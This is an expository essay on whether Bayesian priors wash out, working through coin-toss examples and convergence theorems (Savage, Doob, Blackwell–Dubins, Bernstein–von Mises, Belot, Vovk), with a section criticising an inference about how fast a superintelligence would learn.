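# Do priors wash out with enough observations? Bayesian convergence and learners with different starting points

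## What does it mean for a prior to wash out, and what has been inferred from it?

In Bayesian statistics, a learner starts from a prior, which is the set of probabilities it gives to competing hypotheses before it sees the data, and revises those probabilities by a fixed rule as the data come in. A prior "washes out" when its influence on the learner's conclusions shrinks towards zero as observations accumulate, so that two learners who began far apart end up with nearly the same opinion. Mathematicians have proved several theorems about when this must happen. Statisticians and philosophers have long cared about the result because it bears on whether a subjective starting point spoils an inquiry. It also bears on forecasts about artificial intelligence, since one could try to use it to argue that the design of a very capable learning system hardly affects how quickly it masters a subject.

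### Bayes' rule

Suppose a coin is either fair or weighted to land heads 70% of the time, and nothing else is possible. Call the hypothesis that it is weighted H, and give it a prior probability of 0.5. Now someone tosses the coin and it lands heads. Call that evidence E. The likelihood is the probability that a hypothesis gives to the evidence, here 0.7 if the coin is weighted and 0.5 if it is fair. The posterior is the probability of the hypothesis once the evidence is in, and Bayes' rule says how to get it:

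P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

The vertical bar means "given". P(E) is the probability of a head averaged over both hypotheses, which is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.6. So after one head, the probability that the coin is weighted rises from 0.5 to 0.35 / 0.6, or about 0.58.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes the same operation without the algebra. The learner sets the probability of every possibility the evidence excludes to zero, then scales up the remaining probabilities by a common factor so that they sum to 1. This preserves their ratios, so someone who thought one surviving possibility was twice as likely as another still thinks so afterwards.

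Working with ratios from the outset gives the rule its odds form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds of H are its probability divided by the probability that it is false. A head multiplies the odds by 0.7 / 0.5 = 1.4, and a tail multiplies them by 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. The odds start at 1 to 1, so one head raises them to 1.4 to 1, which is a probability of 0.58, as before. Evidence that doubles the odds is one bit, so a head provides about half a bit.

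The odds form separates the learner's prior from the evidence of the tosses. Ten tosses with seven heads multiply the odds in favour of the weighted coin by about 2.3 for any learner who accepts the same likelihoods. A learner who began at even odds now gives the weighted coin a probability of 0.69, and a sceptic who began at 100 to 1 against gives it 0.02. After 100 tosses with 70 heads, the multiplier is about 3,700, which leaves the first learner at 3,700 to 1 in favour and the sceptic at 37 to 1 in favour. The first learner's odds will always be 100 times the sceptic's, but their probabilities are now 0.9997 and 0.97, which are close enough to count as agreement for most purposes.

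### Ann, Bob and a coin

Real problems rarely have only two hypotheses. The coin's chance of heads, θ, could be any number between 0 and 1. A prior is then a curve over that range, higher where the learner thinks θ is more likely to lie. The Beta distributions are a convenient family of such curves. The height of Beta(a, b) at θ is proportional to θ^(a−1) × (1−θ)^(b−1).

Ann starts with a flat prior, Beta(1, 1), which gives every value of θ the same density. Bob starts with Beta(10, 90), which has a mean of 0.10 and puts more than 99% of its probability on values below 0.2. The coin actually lands heads 70% of the time. Bob's prior density at 0.7 is roughly 10^−35 of its peak, so he treats the true value as extremely unlikely but does not rule it out.

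To update, the learner multiplies the prior curve by the likelihood of h heads and t tails, θ^h × (1−θ)^t, and rescales. The result is another Beta curve, Beta(a + h, b + t). The learner's estimate of the chance of heads on the next toss is the average of that curve, (a + h) / (a + b + n), where n is the number of tosses. The prior works like a + b imaginary tosses made beforehand, two for Ann and a hundred for Bob.

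If exactly 70% of the real tosses land heads, the estimates run as follows.

| Tosses | Heads | Ann's estimate | Bob's estimate | Gap | Weight on Bob's prior guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.40 | 100% |
| 10 | 7 | 0.667 | 0.155 | 0.51 | 91% |
| 100 | 70 | 0.696 | 0.400 | 0.30 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 700 | 0.700 | 0.645 | 0.05 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 7,000 | 0.700 | 0.694 | 0.01 | 1% |

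The gap widens at first, because Ann moves quickly and Bob hardly moves at all. Then it closes, and the last column of the table shows why. Bob's estimate is a weighted average of his original guess and the observed frequency:

Bob's estimate = 100/(100 + n) × 0.10 + n/(100 + n) × 0.70

Bob's hundred imaginary tosses always count, but their share of the total shrinks to half after 100 real tosses and about a hundredth after 10,000. Ann's formula is the same with 2 in place of 100 and 0.50 in place of 0.10. Subtracting each estimate from 0.70 gives an error of 0.4/(2 + n) for Ann and 60/(100 + n) for Bob, and both errors approach zero as n grows.

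The convergence depends heavily on two features of the set-up. Ann and Bob agree that they are watching independent tosses with a fixed chance of heads, and Bob, though confident, gave some probability to every range of values for θ. If he had given zero probability to all values above 0.5, no run of heads could have moved his estimate past 0.5, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, and zero times anything is zero.

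### Why anyone wanted priors to wash out

Bayes' rule specifies how a learner should revise her beliefs but puts almost no limits on the beliefs she starts with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a researcher who sees a hundred ravens, all black. Some coherent priors would make her more confident that the next raven will be black, and others would make her less confident. Philosophers call the search for further rules about where to start "the problem of the priors". Subjective Bayesians permit any coherent prior. Objective Bayesians also require the prior to be free from bias, which they usually take to mean spreading probability evenly unless there is a reason to do otherwise.

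Subjectivists can appeal to washing out when critics object that their view lets anything go. The starting point may be arbitrary, but shared evidence will eventually remove its influence. *Essays on Learning and Induction* gives the standard argument: if two learners give zero probability to exactly the same events, each is certain, according to their own prior, that their opinions will merge as shared information accumulates. *The Problem of the Priors, or Posteriors?* (2025) goes further and treats convergence to the truth as a basic requirement on a Bayesian, so that a good prior is one whose posteriors converge to the truth.

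### From priors to learning algorithms

A machine-learning system rarely has an explicit table of probabilities over hypotheses, but it does tend to favour some hypotheses over others. In 1980, the computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined bias as any reason, other than consistency with the examples, for preferring one generalisation to another. Gordon and desJardins quote his definition and widen it, so that inductive bias in its broadest sense is everything other than the data that determines what a learner concludes.

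AISafety.info, a site of introductory material on AI safety, gives the example of someone who logs their energy level for a few days, joins the points with straight lines, and extends the outermost lines to predict the future. The method works well between closely spaced points. Beyond them, the prediction rises or falls forever, although real energy levels go up and down. No amount of data fixes this, because the fault is in the method itself.

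*Inductive Bias* (2007), an essay by the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, identifies a learner's inductive bias with a prior over whole sequences of observations. Its example is an urn of ten balls, each red or white, drawn one at a time without replacement. One learner knows that the urn holds five of each colour. A second believes that every ball had the same unknown chance of being red, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Both give the first ball a 50% chance of being red. After three reds in a row, the first learner lowers the chance of another red to 2/7, while the second raises it to 4/5. A third learner thinks that a monkey filled the urn at random, picking red a quarter of the time, and so keeps the chance of red at 1/4 whatever colours are drawn.

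Yudkowsky concludes that a bias speeds up learning if it favours the sequences that actually occur, and slows or stops it if it favours others. In the comments under the essay, he compares sense data to light and the prior to a camera. In his analogy, nearly all of the picture comes from the light, but a good camera needs less of it.

A learner is more sample-efficient if it needs less data to reach a given level of performance, and algorithms differ measurably in this. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare summarise a 2020 study of language models by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, in which larger models reached the same performance as smaller ones from fewer samples. In the same study, performance depended strongly on scale and only weakly on the model's shape.

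Sample efficiency also varies by domain, meaning a body of tasks that share structure and a source of feedback, such as chess, protein chemistry or negotiation. The boundaries between domains are partly a matter of judgement. *General intelligence*, an article on the forum LessWrong, points out that driving a red car and driving a blue car seem like separate tasks only to someone who doesn't know what driving involves. It adds that AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, could learn nothing outside the board, such as that a phone call in the night would leave its opponent tired. How far skill in one domain carries over to another is disputed. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) warns against inferring broad ability from excellent performance on one type of task.

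A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. This definition leaves open how the system reached that level of performance and how much experience it needed. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests judging a system's generality by how much it learns rather than how much it knows.

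### The inference

Nobody yet knows what inductive biases a superintelligence would have, as AISafety.info says outright. That is awkward for anyone who wants to forecast which subjects such a system would master first, or how soon. Washing out seems to offer a way round the difficulty:

1. Learners with different priors converge when they see the same data.
2. Learning algorithms differ from one another in the way that priors do.
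3. A superintelligence would have enough data in every domain that matters.
4. So one can ignore the differences between learning algorithms when predicting how fast a superintelligence would learn each domain.

This argument is reconstructed from parts that circulate separately, and no known author has made it in full. The closest published match to the first two premises is a short blog post, *The “it” in AI models is the dataset*, by James Betker (2023), a researcher then at OpenAI. After a year of training generative models, he thought that almost any model with enough parameters and training time converges "to the same point" on a given dataset. He reported that image generators with quite different designs produced the same images, and concluded that a model's behaviour comes only from its dataset. The post is one practitioner's impression and includes no measurements. Research on the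 inner workings of models gives it only partial support. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that different models often represent the same concepts in similar ways, though far from identical ones. Betker also makes no claim about how fast models converge, only that they do if they train "for long enough". He treats architecture as a means of delivering computation efficiently, which implies that it affects how much computation convergence takes.

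*Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), which does apply Bayesian reasoning to the pace of machine learning, reaches a different conclusion. It models a superintelligent agent as a Bayesian reasoner and argues that the agent could improve its predictions only to a limited extent by rewriting itself. If so, better algorithms are no substitute for data, but some algorithms may still use data better than others. One critic in the online discussion of the paper objected to this model, arguing that reasoning involves more than repeatedly applying Bayes' theorem. The same objection would count against the second premise above.

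Even if all three premises are granted, the argument is missing a step. The first premise is about where learners end up, but the conclusion is about how fast they get there. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) separates two similar questions, how much more capable than humans an AI could become and how easily it could acquire that capability. An answer to one need not answer the other. Ann and Bob converge, but Ann comes within 0.01 of the right answer after about 40 tosses, while Bob needs 5,900.

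A defender of the inference can appeal to the third premise and reply that, if data are plentiful enough, both learners will be past the slow stretch before anyone checks. That might be right in some domains, but the argument then depends mostly on how much data is enough, and 1,000 tosses are enough for Ann but too few for Bob. The defender might add that a superintelligence would be unusually sample-efficient and so would need little data in any domain. But learning algorithms differ in sample efficiency, and the conclusion was supposed to let a forecaster ignore such differences.

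How much the difference matters in practice also depends on how quickly observations arrive. At one toss a second, Ann has her answer in under a minute and Bob in an hour and forty minutes. At one toss a day, Ann waits about six weeks and Bob sixteen years.

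## When must two Bayesian learners come to agree?

We can see from a formula that Ann and Bob converge, because both have Beta priors and both treat the tosses as independent. In general, learners may have any priors about any kind of data, so a guarantee of convergence has to come from theorems. These theorems differ in how much the learners must already have in common and in what counts as agreement.

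### A finite list of hypotheses

The statistician Leonard Savage proved an early and much-cited convergence result in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). His learner has a finite list of hypotheses, one of which is true, and gives each of them a positive probability. Each hypothesis specifies a different probability distribution over the possible observations, and the observations are independent under each hypothesis. Savage showed that, as observations accumulate, the chance that the learner's probability for the true hypothesis exceeds any given level below 1 tends to 1.

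The coin that is either fair or lands heads 70% of the time shows why. On a logarithmic scale, a head adds 0.49 bits in favour of the weighted coin and a tail takes away 0.74. If the coin is weighted, the average toss adds 0.7 × 0.49 − 0.3 × 0.74, or about 0.12 bits. If it is fair, the average toss takes away about 0.13. By the law of large numbers, the average over many tosses settles near the value for the true coin, so the running total grows without limit in favour of the true hypothesis. The sceptic's starting odds of 100 to 1 amount to a fixed 6.6 bits, which stop mattering once the total is large enough.

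Savage's learners have different priors, but they consider the same list of hypotheses, the true one is on it, and they agree on how probable each observation would be under each hypothesis. If they disagreed about those probabilities, seeing a coin land heads could move their opinions in opposite directions.

### A continuous range of hypotheses

The mathematician Joseph Doob had already dealt in 1949 with unknowns that can take any value in a range, such as the coin's chance of heads. He assumed that the observations are independent once the value is fixed, and that different values give the data different distributions. According to QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture for economists, he concluded that the posterior concentrates on the true value, except possibly when that value lies in a set to which the learner's own prior gives probability zero.

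That exception can be large. Doob's theorem holds even if Bob rules out every chance of heads above 0.5, because he fails only when the true chance is in the half of the range he ruled out. Bob's mistake is easy to see, but when the unknown has infinitely many dimensions, a learner can also fail at values that her prior does not appear to exclude, as Persi Diaconis and David Freedman showed in 1986.

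### Measuring agreement about everything at once

Savage and Doob both start from a shared family of hypotheses. In 1962, the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins dropped that requirement and asked when two learners would come to agree about everything still to happen. They measured agreement by the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two learners give to the same event.

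Suppose a wheel has five sectors, and two learners, Pat and Quinn, give these probabilities to where it stops:

| | Sector 1 | Sector 2 | Sector 3 | Sector 4 | Sector 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pat | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Quinn | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The distance between them is 0.2 because they differ by that much about sector 5 and by no more than that about any other event, including combinations of sectors. A quicker way to calculate it is to add up the absolute differences for all the sectors and halve the total. The distance is 0 when two people agree about everything, and 1 when one of them is certain of an event that the other considers impossible.

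QuantEcon uses these numbers to show that shared evidence can increase disagreement. An announcement might first reveal only whether the wheel stopped in sectors 1–2 or in sectors 3–5. If it stopped in sectors 1–2, Pat gives each of the two a probability of one half while Quinn is sure of sector 2, so the distance between them rises to 0.5. If it stopped in sectors 3–5, the distance falls to 0.17. The expected distance is 0.23 under Quinn's probabilities and 0.30 under Pat's, so both learners should expect the announcement to increase their disagreement. A second announcement names the sector, and the distance drops to zero. Because disagreement can grow before it shrinks, a theorem about merging can only concern the long run.

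### The Blackwell–Dubins theorem

Suppose Pat and Quinn now watch an endless sequence of observations and update by Bayes' rule. Pat's prior P and Quinn's prior Q are probability distributions over whole infinite sequences. The observations need not be independent, and Pat and Quinn need not share a list of hypotheses. The main condition is absolute continuity, which means that Pat gives positive probability to every event to which Quinn does. Blackwell and Dubins proved that, with probability 1 according to Quinn, the total variation distance between their forecasts of the entire remaining sequence tends to zero. If Quinn also gives positive probability to every event to which Pat does, this convergence has probability 1 according to Pat too.

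The condition can hold in only one direction. Suppose, as in an exercise from QuantEcon, that Quinn spreads her prior evenly over chances of heads between 0 and 0.5, while Pat spreads his evenly between 0 and 1. Quinn is certain that they will merge, but Pat gives merging a probability of only 0.5. If the true chance is below 0.5, Pat learns this, as Quinn already believed, and the distance between them goes to 0. If it is above 0.5, Pat learns this but Quinn cannot, and the distance goes to 1.

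The proof follows a single number, the ratio of the probabilities that the two learners gave in advance to the data so far:

Z(n) = Q(first n observations) / P(first n observations)

The next observation x multiplies the ratio by Q(x | past) / P(x | past). To calculate the expected value of this multiplier, Pat weights each possible value by his own probability for x. His probabilities cancel, leaving the sum of Quinn's probabilities over all possible x, which is 1. So Pat's expected value for the next ratio is always the current ratio. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. For instance, if Pat is sure that a coin is fair and Quinn is sure that it lands heads 70% of the time, a head multiplies the ratio by 1.4 and a tail by 0.6. Pat considers heads and tails equally likely, so his expected multiplier is the average of 1.4 and 0.6, which is 1.

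Doob had proved that a martingale that cannot go below zero eventually settles at a limit. Absolute continuity adds that, according to Quinn, the limit is neither zero nor infinite. But if the ratio has nearly stopped moving at a positive value, the multipliers still to come must be close to 1, and that means that Pat and Quinn are giving nearly the same probabilities to whatever happens next. The distance between their forecasts after n observations has an exact formula:

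distance = (Pat's expected value of |Z(∞) − Z(n)|, given the data so far) / (2 × Z(n))

Here Z(∞) is the limit. The top line measures how far the ratio is from that limit and shrinks to zero, while the bottom line converges to a positive number.

For learners like Ann and Bob, QuantEcon shows that the ratio of the probabilities they assign to the data converges to the ratio of their prior densities at the long-run frequency of heads. With their original priors and a frequency of 0.7, the ratio of Bob's probability to Ann's settles at about 2 × 10^−34. This means Ann's prior predicted the data better by about 112 bits. Bob never makes up that loss, but he eventually agrees with Ann because it stops growing.

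Merging in total variation is also a much stricter standard than agreement about the next observation. After 10,000 tosses with 7,000 heads, Ann's and Bob's probabilities of heads on the next toss differ by only 0.006. But Ann gives a probability of about 0.74 that the long-run frequency of heads will exceed 0.697, and Bob gives 0.26, so their total variation distance is still about 0.48. Blackwell and Dubins proved that such a distance must converge to zero, but their theorem gives no rate.

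### What absolute continuity demands

Ronald Miller and Chris Sanchirico think that requiring two learners to agree on what is possible is a strong assumption, though it sounds modest. In *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"* (1996), they reprove the theorem in terms of bets to show this. They begin with two people who are each certain of a different fixed chance.

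Suppose Pat is sure that the coin is fair and Quinn is sure that it lands heads 70% of the time. Quinn pays Pat $6 on every tail, and Pat pays Quinn $4 on every head. Pat expects to gain 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 4, or $1 a toss. Quinn expects to gain 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6, which is also $1 a toss. On a single toss, this is an ordinary difference of opinion. But over an endless series, the law of large numbers makes Pat certain that his average winnings will approach $1 a toss, and Quinn equally certain that hers will. Since one's winnings are the other's losses, each is sure of something the other considers impossible, and absolute continuity fails.

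The proof extends this to any two learners. Suppose Quinn thinks that she and Pat might disagree for ever, by at least some fixed amount, about events that a finite number of observations will decide. Whenever they disagree, they can make a bet that both expect to win, wait for it to resolve, and make another. The stakes stay bounded because the disagreement never falls below the fixed amount. In the long run, each is again certain of winning on average. They can't both win, so two people who agree about what is possible cannot expect to disagree for ever.

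Miller and Sanchirico conclude that this convergence is less impressive than it seems, because absolute continuity is a strong assumption. A prior over infinite sequences amounts to a forecast for the next observation after every possible history. If two people each chose these forecasts at random, nobody would expect the two sets to become more alike as the histories got longer, yet absolute continuity forces them to. With finitely many possibilities, the condition only rules out giving zero probability to something the other learner considers possible, so a uniform prior always satisfies it. With infinite sequences, the most even-handed prior treats each observation as a fair coin toss. It gives every finite record of the same length the same probability, but it gives probability zero to every long-run frequency other than one half. Restricting both learners to a countable list of sequences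 makes the condition as easy to satisfy as in the finite case, but then they have settled most of their disagreement before the first observation.

How alike the forecasts must become depends on all the differences taken together. Suppose Pat and Quinn expect a series of independent instrument readings with the same random scatter. Pat thinks each reading is centred on 0, while Quinn thinks the mth reading is centred on 2/m. Absolute continuity holds, and after 100 readings the total variation distance between their forecasts of the whole future is down to 0.08. Now let Quinn centre the mth reading on 2/√m instead. Her forecasts of any single reading still approach Pat's, but so slowly that the small differences add up to unlimited evidence for telling the two forecasters apart, and the distance stays at 1. This second pair satisfies what economists call weak merging, which covers forecasts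 over any fixed stretch ahead, but never achieves strong merging, which covers the whole future.

Absolute continuity is both necessary and sufficient for strong merging. Stewart and Nielsen, in *Another Approach to Consensus and Maximally Informed Opinions with Increasing Evidence*, credit Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer with showing this in 1994.

The theorem also assumes countable additivity, which is easier to overlook. This means that for any infinite sequence of mutually exclusive events, the probability that one of them happens equals the sum of their probabilities. Savage's axioms for rational belief do not require this. In *Merging and Testing Opinions*, Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni (2014) construct learners who obey Savage's axioms and start with compatible opinions, yet go on disagreeing whatever they observe. Their probabilities match for every finite record of data and differ only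 about infinite ones, so no finite amount of data can favour either learner.

### Richer hypotheses and larger groups

Blackwell and Dubins worked with events, which are sets of infinite sequences. Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir (1982) proved a similar result for sentences, which are closer to how scientists state hypotheses. Their language contains arithmetic and some empirical vocabulary, so it can express "every raven is black". A learner has a probability for each sentence and discovers, one at a time, whether the sentences on a list of evidence are true. The evidence must separate the possible worlds, meaning that any two different worlds differ on the truth of at least one sentence on the list.

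Gaifman and Snir showed that, under that condition, the learner's probability for any sentence tends to 1 if it is true and to 0 if it is false, in all worlds except a set to which she gives probability zero. They also showed that two learners who give probability zero to the same sentences will merge, meaning that the largest gap between their probabilities, across all sentences in the language, tends to zero. Both results require the evidence to separate the worlds. If two theories differ only about something that no observation could reveal, the evidence does not separate them, and the theorem gives no reason to expect agreement about which is true.

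Even if every pair of learners eventually agrees, that does not guarantee that the whole group ever agrees at one time. For example, an endless line of people could all start with Bob's estimate of 0.10, with the first person giving it the weight of 100 imaginary tosses, the second 1,000, the third 10,000, and so on. Any two of them would eventually agree, but however many tosses they had all seen, someone further down the line would have hardly changed their estimate.

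Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld (1990) found a condition that rules this out. Suppose a set consists of finitely many priors, any two of which satisfy absolute continuity in both directions, together with every weighted average of them. The whole set then merges uniformly, so for any tolerance there is one moment after which every pair of opinions in the set stays within that tolerance. Stewart and Nielsen explain that each member's posterior is a weighted average of the posteriors from the original priors, so no two members can be further apart than the two most distant of those original posteriors. The result also applies to one person who cannot settle on a single prior and works with a range of them, in which case the evidence narrows the range.

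Stewart and Nielsen extend the theorem to evidence that is never quite certain, such as a glimpse by candlelight that makes a cloth seem more likely to be green. The extension requires further assumptions, including that a learner's present probabilities equal the average of the probabilities she expects to have later.

### A coin with one fixed chance of heads

Strictly speaking, none of these theorems guarantees that Ann and Bob merge when the coin's chance of heads is exactly 0.7. Their priors are smooth curves, so each gives probability zero to any exact long-run frequency, including 0.7. Blackwell and Dubins guarantee merging except on some set of sequences to which the learners give probability zero, and the sequences this coin is likely to produce all belong to such a set.

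The Bernstein–von Mises theorem gives conditions under which two learners come to agree when the model has a fixed, finite number of parameters. The model must be correct, the probabilities of the data must vary smoothly with the parameters, and enough data must be able to tell different parameter values apart. The true value must not be at the edge of its range, and the prior density must be continuous and positive at that value. As the data accumulate, the total variation distance between the posterior and a normal distribution then tends to zero. The normal distribution is centred on the value that best fits the data, and its width depends on the number of observations and how sharply each one discriminates between neighbouring values. Neither the centre nor the width depends on the prior, so the posteriors of two learners who satisfy the conditions approach the same distribution.

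For the coin, the bell curve is centred on the observed frequency of heads and its standard deviation is √(θ(1−θ)/n), which is 0.0046 after 10,000 tosses if θ is 0.7. Bob's estimate is below the observed frequency by 60/(100 + n). After 10,000 tosses this gap is 0.0059, larger than the standard deviation, which explains why he and Ann are so far apart in total variation. But the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n, faster than the standard deviation, which shrinks as 1/√n. By a million tosses the gap is about an eighth of the standard deviation, and the total variation distance has fallen to about 0.05.

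Unlike Doob's guarantee, this one holds at each true value that meets the conditions, whatever probability the learner gave it beforehand. But it requires the model to be correct and to have finitely many parameters.

### Agreeing and being wrong

Learners can still merge when their model is wrong. As before, the coin lands heads 70% of the time, but Ann and Bob now have priors that rule out any chance of heads above 0.5. Ann spreads her probability evenly from 0 to 0.5, and Bob's density rises in proportion to θ over that range. Ann's first forecast of heads is 0.25 and Bob's is 0.33.

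After 1,000 tosses with 700 heads, both learners forecast 0.499. Their posteriors are concentrated near the upper limit of 0.5, the closest value to 0.7 that their priors allow, and the total variation distance between them is about 0.001. Both forecasts are about 0.2 too low. More tosses will bring the learners closer to each other, but their error will stay at about 0.2. Someone who knew only that their opinions had converged could not tell whether they were right.

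The Blackwell–Dubins theorem also gives a result about truth if we replace Quinn's prior with the process that actually generates the data. Pat's forecasts then merge with the true probabilities, provided that he gives positive probability to every event that has positive probability under the true process. With a finite list of hypotheses, he meets this condition by giving the true one a positive probability.

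A smooth prior over a continuous range does not satisfy this condition. Even the original Ann, who ruled nothing out, gives probability zero to a long-run frequency of exactly 0.7, which is certain under the true process. QuantEcon points out that with priors like hers, forecasts of the entire future therefore stay at a distance of 1 from the truth for ever. This failure is much milder than the other one, because her forecast of the next toss still converges to 0.7, which is what matters for most practical purposes.

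### Certain by whose lights?

Most of these theorems contain the phrase "with probability 1", and that probability is the learner's own. Clark Glymour objected to this in 1980, as did John Earman in 1992, and Gordon Belot has since developed the objection. A Bayesian's certainty that she will succeed reflects her own opinions, and she would have it even if she were wrong about which sequences could occur. For example, if Bob has ruled out every chance above 0.5, he is still certain that he will find the coin's true chance, even if it is above 0.5.

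The original Ann and Bob come to agree without any such qualification, whatever sequence of heads and tails they see, even one that an opponent has designed to confuse them. After n tosses, their forecasts of the next one differ by less than 89/(n + 100). This bound follows from the formulas for their estimates and requires no assumption about how probable the sequence is. Their forecasts need not be close to a true chance of heads, since the sequence may not have one.

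It is harder to guarantee that all of a learner's opinions settle down on every possible sequence. *Essays on Learning and Induction* shows that this happens if and only if the prior probabilities of the propositions she learns never become arbitrarily small. Coin tossing violates this condition, because someone who thinks the coin is fair gives any particular record of 20 tosses a probability of about one in a million, and longer records even lower probabilities. To satisfy the condition in every inquiry, a learner would have to give every possible proposition a probability above some fixed positive number. Nielsen, who wrote the essays, concedes that many readers will find this unacceptable, and suggests that Bayesians may prefer to give up the claim to objectivity.

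Brian Skyrms answered the complaint in 1984. If a learner gives probability zero to the sequences on which she fails, he argued, she does not believe that she is on one of them, so it makes no sense to ask her why she shouldn't worry. Zaffora Blando (2024) concludes in *Pride and Probability* that anyone committed to coherent probabilities cannot also be a sceptic about learning from experience. That seems right, but the argument relies on the learner's prior, so it only helps people who already accept that prior and doesn't answer a critic who asks whether it is any good.

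### Belot's charge of immodesty

Belot argued in 2013 that this certainty is a defect. In his view, Bayesians cannot admit even a small chance of failing in the long run, although they know they would fail on many possible sequences. He used a topological sense of "typical", which does not depend on anyone's prior, to argue that these sequences are typical.

No finite record of coin tosses can settle whether every toss from some point on lands tails, since any record could continue with nothing but tails or with heads that keep recurring. Belot calls a prior open-minded about such a hypothesis if, whatever the data so far, some continuation would bring the hypothesis's probability to at least a half and another would bring it below a half. A learner has such a prior if she gives a probability of 0.5 to the coin being fair and divides the other 0.5 among all the sequences that end in unbroken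 tails. She will come to believe the hypothesis after a long enough run of tails and doubt it after a long enough mixture of heads and tails.

Someone who chose the tosses could use this to keep her probability from ever settling at 0 or 1. He would supply tails until it reached a half, then a mixture of heads and tails until it fell below a half, and repeat this forever.

In the topological sense, nearly all sequences are of this kind. A set of sequences is nowhere dense if every finite record can be extended to a longer one that no sequence in the set begins with. A set is meagre if it is the union of countably many nowhere dense sets. Mathematicians treat meagre sets as small and everything outside a meagre set as typical. Consider the set of sequences on which the learner's probability stays below a half from the 100th toss onwards. Because she is open-minded, any record can be extended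 so that her probability rises to a half or more after that toss, so the set is nowhere dense. The same holds for the sequences on which her probability stays at a half or above, and for any other starting point in place of the 100th toss. Whenever the learner succeeds, her probability must eventually stay on one side of a half, so every sequence on which she succeeds belongs to one of these countably many sets. She therefore succeeds only on a meagre set, even though she is certain that she will succeed.

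The mathematics is correct, but it shows that a learner is overconfident only if she should expect what is topologically typical, and there is good reason to doubt that she should. As Zaffora Blando notes, the sequences in which the frequency of heads settles at one half also form a meagre set. In the typical sequence, the frequency never settles. A gambler who expected what is topologically typical would have to expect this of an ordinary coin. Jessi Cisewski and colleagues objected along these lines in 2018 that Belot's standard itself requires extreme opinions.

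Other replies accept the problem and change the Bayesian framework. Adam Elga (2016) pointed out that the learner's certainty depends on countable additivity. Bayesians who do not regard that as a requirement of rationality can have priors that leave room for failure, so Belot's charge of immodesty does not apply to them. But Pomatto and colleagues show that learners without countable additivity may never merge, so dropping the assumption also removes the guarantee that priors wash out.

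Simon Huttegger (2015) questioned the use of infinite sequences, since no learner ever sees one and some of Belot's events differ only in ways that would take infinitely many observations to detect. He replaced the usual events with a metric Boolean algebra, which treats two events as the same if the probability that exactly one of them happens is zero. The set on which the learner fails then counts as the impossible event, so the charge of immodesty no longer applies. This approach suits a learner with finite data, but her own prior determines which events count as the same, so a critic who distrusts the prior may feel that it moves the problem without solving it.

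Zaffora Blando keeps the framework and asks how often the two notions of typicality conflict. The answer depends on how closely finite data can approximate the quantity the learner wants to know. If the question is whether the coin will ever land heads, the first head answers it, and a learner can fail only on the single sequence of unbroken tails. She proves that convergence to the truth is topologically typical for several classes of problem that are close to continuous, which roughly means that an initial stretch of data determines the answer to a good approximation. But every sufficiently complex class of problems contains some for which convergence is atypical. Belot's conflict is therefore real and widespread, but it concerns questions like whether the tails will go on for ever and does not arise for questions that a finite record can decide.

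### Agree or lose money

In *Convergence of opinions*, Vovk (2023) states the merging theorem without relying on anyone's prior. He begins with two forecasters who agree about everything except two events. Each gives one of the events a probability of one in a million and the other a probability of zero, but they disagree about which is which. Absolute continuity fails in both directions, so the Blackwell–Dubins theorem does not apply, even though the forecasters almost completely agree.

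Vovk's version is a game. At each step, two forecasters announce probabilities for the whole future, which they may choose by any method. A third player, Sceptic, starts with one unit of money against each forecaster and bets at that forecaster's odds. A forecaster is discredited if Sceptic's money against him grows without limit. When each observation has finitely many possible outcomes, Vovk proves that Sceptic has a strategy that guarantees one of three results on every sequence: the forecasts converge in total variation, the first forecaster is discredited, or the second one is.

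The strategy profits from the forecasters' disagreement. Suppose one forecaster always gives heads a probability of 0.5 and the other always gives it 0.7. Against the first, Sceptic bets so that a head multiplies his money by 1.21 and a tail by 0.79. Against the second, a head multiplies it by 0.86 and a tail by 1.32. Each bet is fair at that forecaster's odds. The product of Sceptic's two sums grows by about 4.4% on each toss, whichever way the coin lands. After 100 tosses the product is about 70 times its starting value, so at least one of the sums must have grown more than eightfold. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time, that sum is the one against the forecaster who said 0.5. The forecasters can stop Sceptic from profiting only if their probabilities converge.

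Vovk considers it a big disadvantage that his theorem, like the original, is only asymptotic. More precise results of this kind exist, but they cover only forecasts of the next observation.

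## When do learners go on disagreeing however much they observe?

The guarantees of agreement all have conditions, and learners can violate them in several ways. In the cases below, the learners see the same observations and apply Bayes' rule correctly, but more data of the same kind need not lead them to agree.

### Certainty about the wrong thing

A learner with no obviously dogmatic opinion can still be unable to learn. The learner in *Inductive Bias* who thinks that a monkey filled the urn does revise some of her opinions. After three reds, her estimate of how many of the ten balls were red at the start rises from 2.5 to 4.75. But three of those have already been drawn, so she expects 1.75 reds among the remaining seven, still 1/4 of them. Because she has no doubts about how the monkey picks, she learns nothing about the remaining balls from the ones she has seen.

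With an endless series of coin tosses, the same certainty means giving probability zero to every long-run frequency except one. Suppose two learners are sure that the tosses are independent, but one is sure that the chance of heads is 0.25 and the other that it is 0.5. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time, their forecasts for heads on the next toss will still be 0.25 and 0.5 after a million tosses.

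A very small probability, unlike zero, can grow with observations. Suppose the first learner assigns a probability of one in a million to the possibility that the coin has some other fixed chance of heads, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. After seeing 28 heads in 40 tosses, she considers this possibility about ten times as likely as her original view.

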